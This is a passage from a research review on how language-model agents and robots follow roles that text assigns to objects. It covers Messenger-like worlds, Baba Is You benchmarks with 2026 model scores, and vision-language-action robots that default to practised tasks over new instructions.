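| Survival and task dependency | 1.5 | 4.9 |

Giving GPT-4 the rules as text more than tripled its reward in the altered world. IfR, which had to work out the rules over five episodes, got a reward of 3.3 there, so the text helped GPT-4 more than five episodes of experience did.

Scores in the two worlds differed by 6.2 points without the rules and 3.0 points with them, so about half of the original gap came from not knowing the rules. Tang and colleagues attribute the rest to difficulty in understanding and applying rules that contradict common sense. Some of it is probably because one world is harder, since the freshly trained DreamerV3 also scored 1.9 points lower there. The loss that old beliefs could explain is therefore fairly small and uncertain.

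Text can also mislead an agent. When Tang and colleagues put the *default* rules into GPT-4's prompt, its reward in the task-dependency world fell from 5.0 to 1.8. Those rules were wrong for that world, and GPT-4 apparently trusted them more than its own observations. Txt2π had a correct manual but failed because it carried over old roles, so the two agents need different corrections.

An agent could use RoleWorld's probabilities to combine reading and testing. A manual could set the starting guesses, and feedback could overturn them if the manual was wrong. Xiao and colleagues did not try this, since their agent gets its starting guesses only from the default world.

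### Baba Is You: roles written on the board

In the puzzle game Baba Is You, word tiles on the board assign roles to objects. Three tiles in a row reading "wall is stop" make the walls solid, and "flag is win" makes the flag the goal. The player can push the tiles to change these rules. Breaking up "wall is stop" lets the player walk through walls, and forming "wall is win" makes any wall the goal.

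A player therefore has to follow the roles that the tiles currently state, as in Messenger, and also work out how to rearrange the tiles. In *Baba Is AI*, Cloos, Jens and colleagues (2024) tested these abilities separately with a simplified version of the game. They showed GPT-4o and two Gemini 1.5 models ten example boards with winning plans, then asked them to plan for new boards.

When the models only had to go to the object named by the winning rule, GPT-4o was right every time on four of five types of board, including those with a distracting object. All three models did worse when a second winning rule named an object that wasn't there. They did much worse when they had to combine rule changes in a new way. On three boards with the same objects but different solutions, the models averaged between 15% and 20%. So even in 2024, following a stated role was much easier for them than rearranging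 roles.

Models also struggled to move the tiles. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of several video games, found that models without extended reasoning usually managed only to break "wall is stop", and largely by accident. Models sometimes had a sound plan, such as forming "flag is win" at a particular place, but failed to work out how the tiles would move when pushed. A researcher who looked only at the final score could mistake this for a failure to understand roles.

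Newer models have surpassed these results. For *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Migdał and Grabowski extracted the original game's levels and logic and gave models a text interface for moving, undoing and restarting. *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro* (Migdał, 2026) reports scores from August 2026. Each model had three attempts at each of the eight introductory levels. Most models that solved at least seven then had one attempt at each of 15 harder levels.

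| Model | Introductory attempts solved | Harder levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 14 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 14 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 14 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 14 of 15 |
| Grok 4.6 | 96% | 13 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 75% | 13 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63% | n/a |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21% | n/a |

The strongest models clearly can follow and change the roles that text assigns to familiar objects. Judging by Luna's 63%, RoleWorld's results come from models well below the best available, and a stronger player might need RoleWorld's guidance less.

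Memorised solutions don't seem to explain the high scores. Migdał and Grabowski had Claude Fable 5 check 522 winning runs, and it found only one in which a model recalled a walkthrough. That walkthrough was for a different level, and the model won by ordinary search. In another run, Gemini 3.5 Flash got stuck, mistook the level for one called "Prison", applied that level's solution and failed. This mistake resembles the identity–role shortcut, except that the model misidentified a whole level rather than an entity, and used a remembered solution instead of reading the board.

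The benchmark still doesn't measure how much familiar names interfere. A test could swap two nouns throughout each level, such as "wall" and "flag", both on the tiles and on the board. The same moves would still solve the level. If a model solved fewer of the swapped levels, the likely cause would be its expectations about walls and flags.

### Robots that act on the scene

Vision-language-action models combine both sources of bias. They usually start from a model pretrained on images and text, but they learn to act from a much smaller set of robot recordings. *When Vision Overrides Language* found that these models tend to repeat the task they were trained on in a scene, even when given a different instruction.

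A robot with this habit can still have a high success rate on practised tasks. To detect the habit, researchers need a scene that allows at least two tasks, such as opening a drawer and picking up a cup, and they have to ask for each one, as with Messenger's identical grids. Running the same scene with a blank instruction shows which task the robot does by default.

It also helps to record which object the robot reaches for first. A robot that reaches for the cup and drops it has understood the instruction but lacks the skill to carry it out. If it opens the drawer instead, it has probably responded to the scene rather than the instruction.

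Even this would not fully test held-out roles, because a cup that the robot has only ever picked up may still be the object to pick up under the new instruction. A full test would need an instruction that gives a familiar object a new function, such as using the cup to hold a door open. The robot would also need to have practised that function with other objects. Otherwise, a failure could simply mean that it had never learned to hold a door open.
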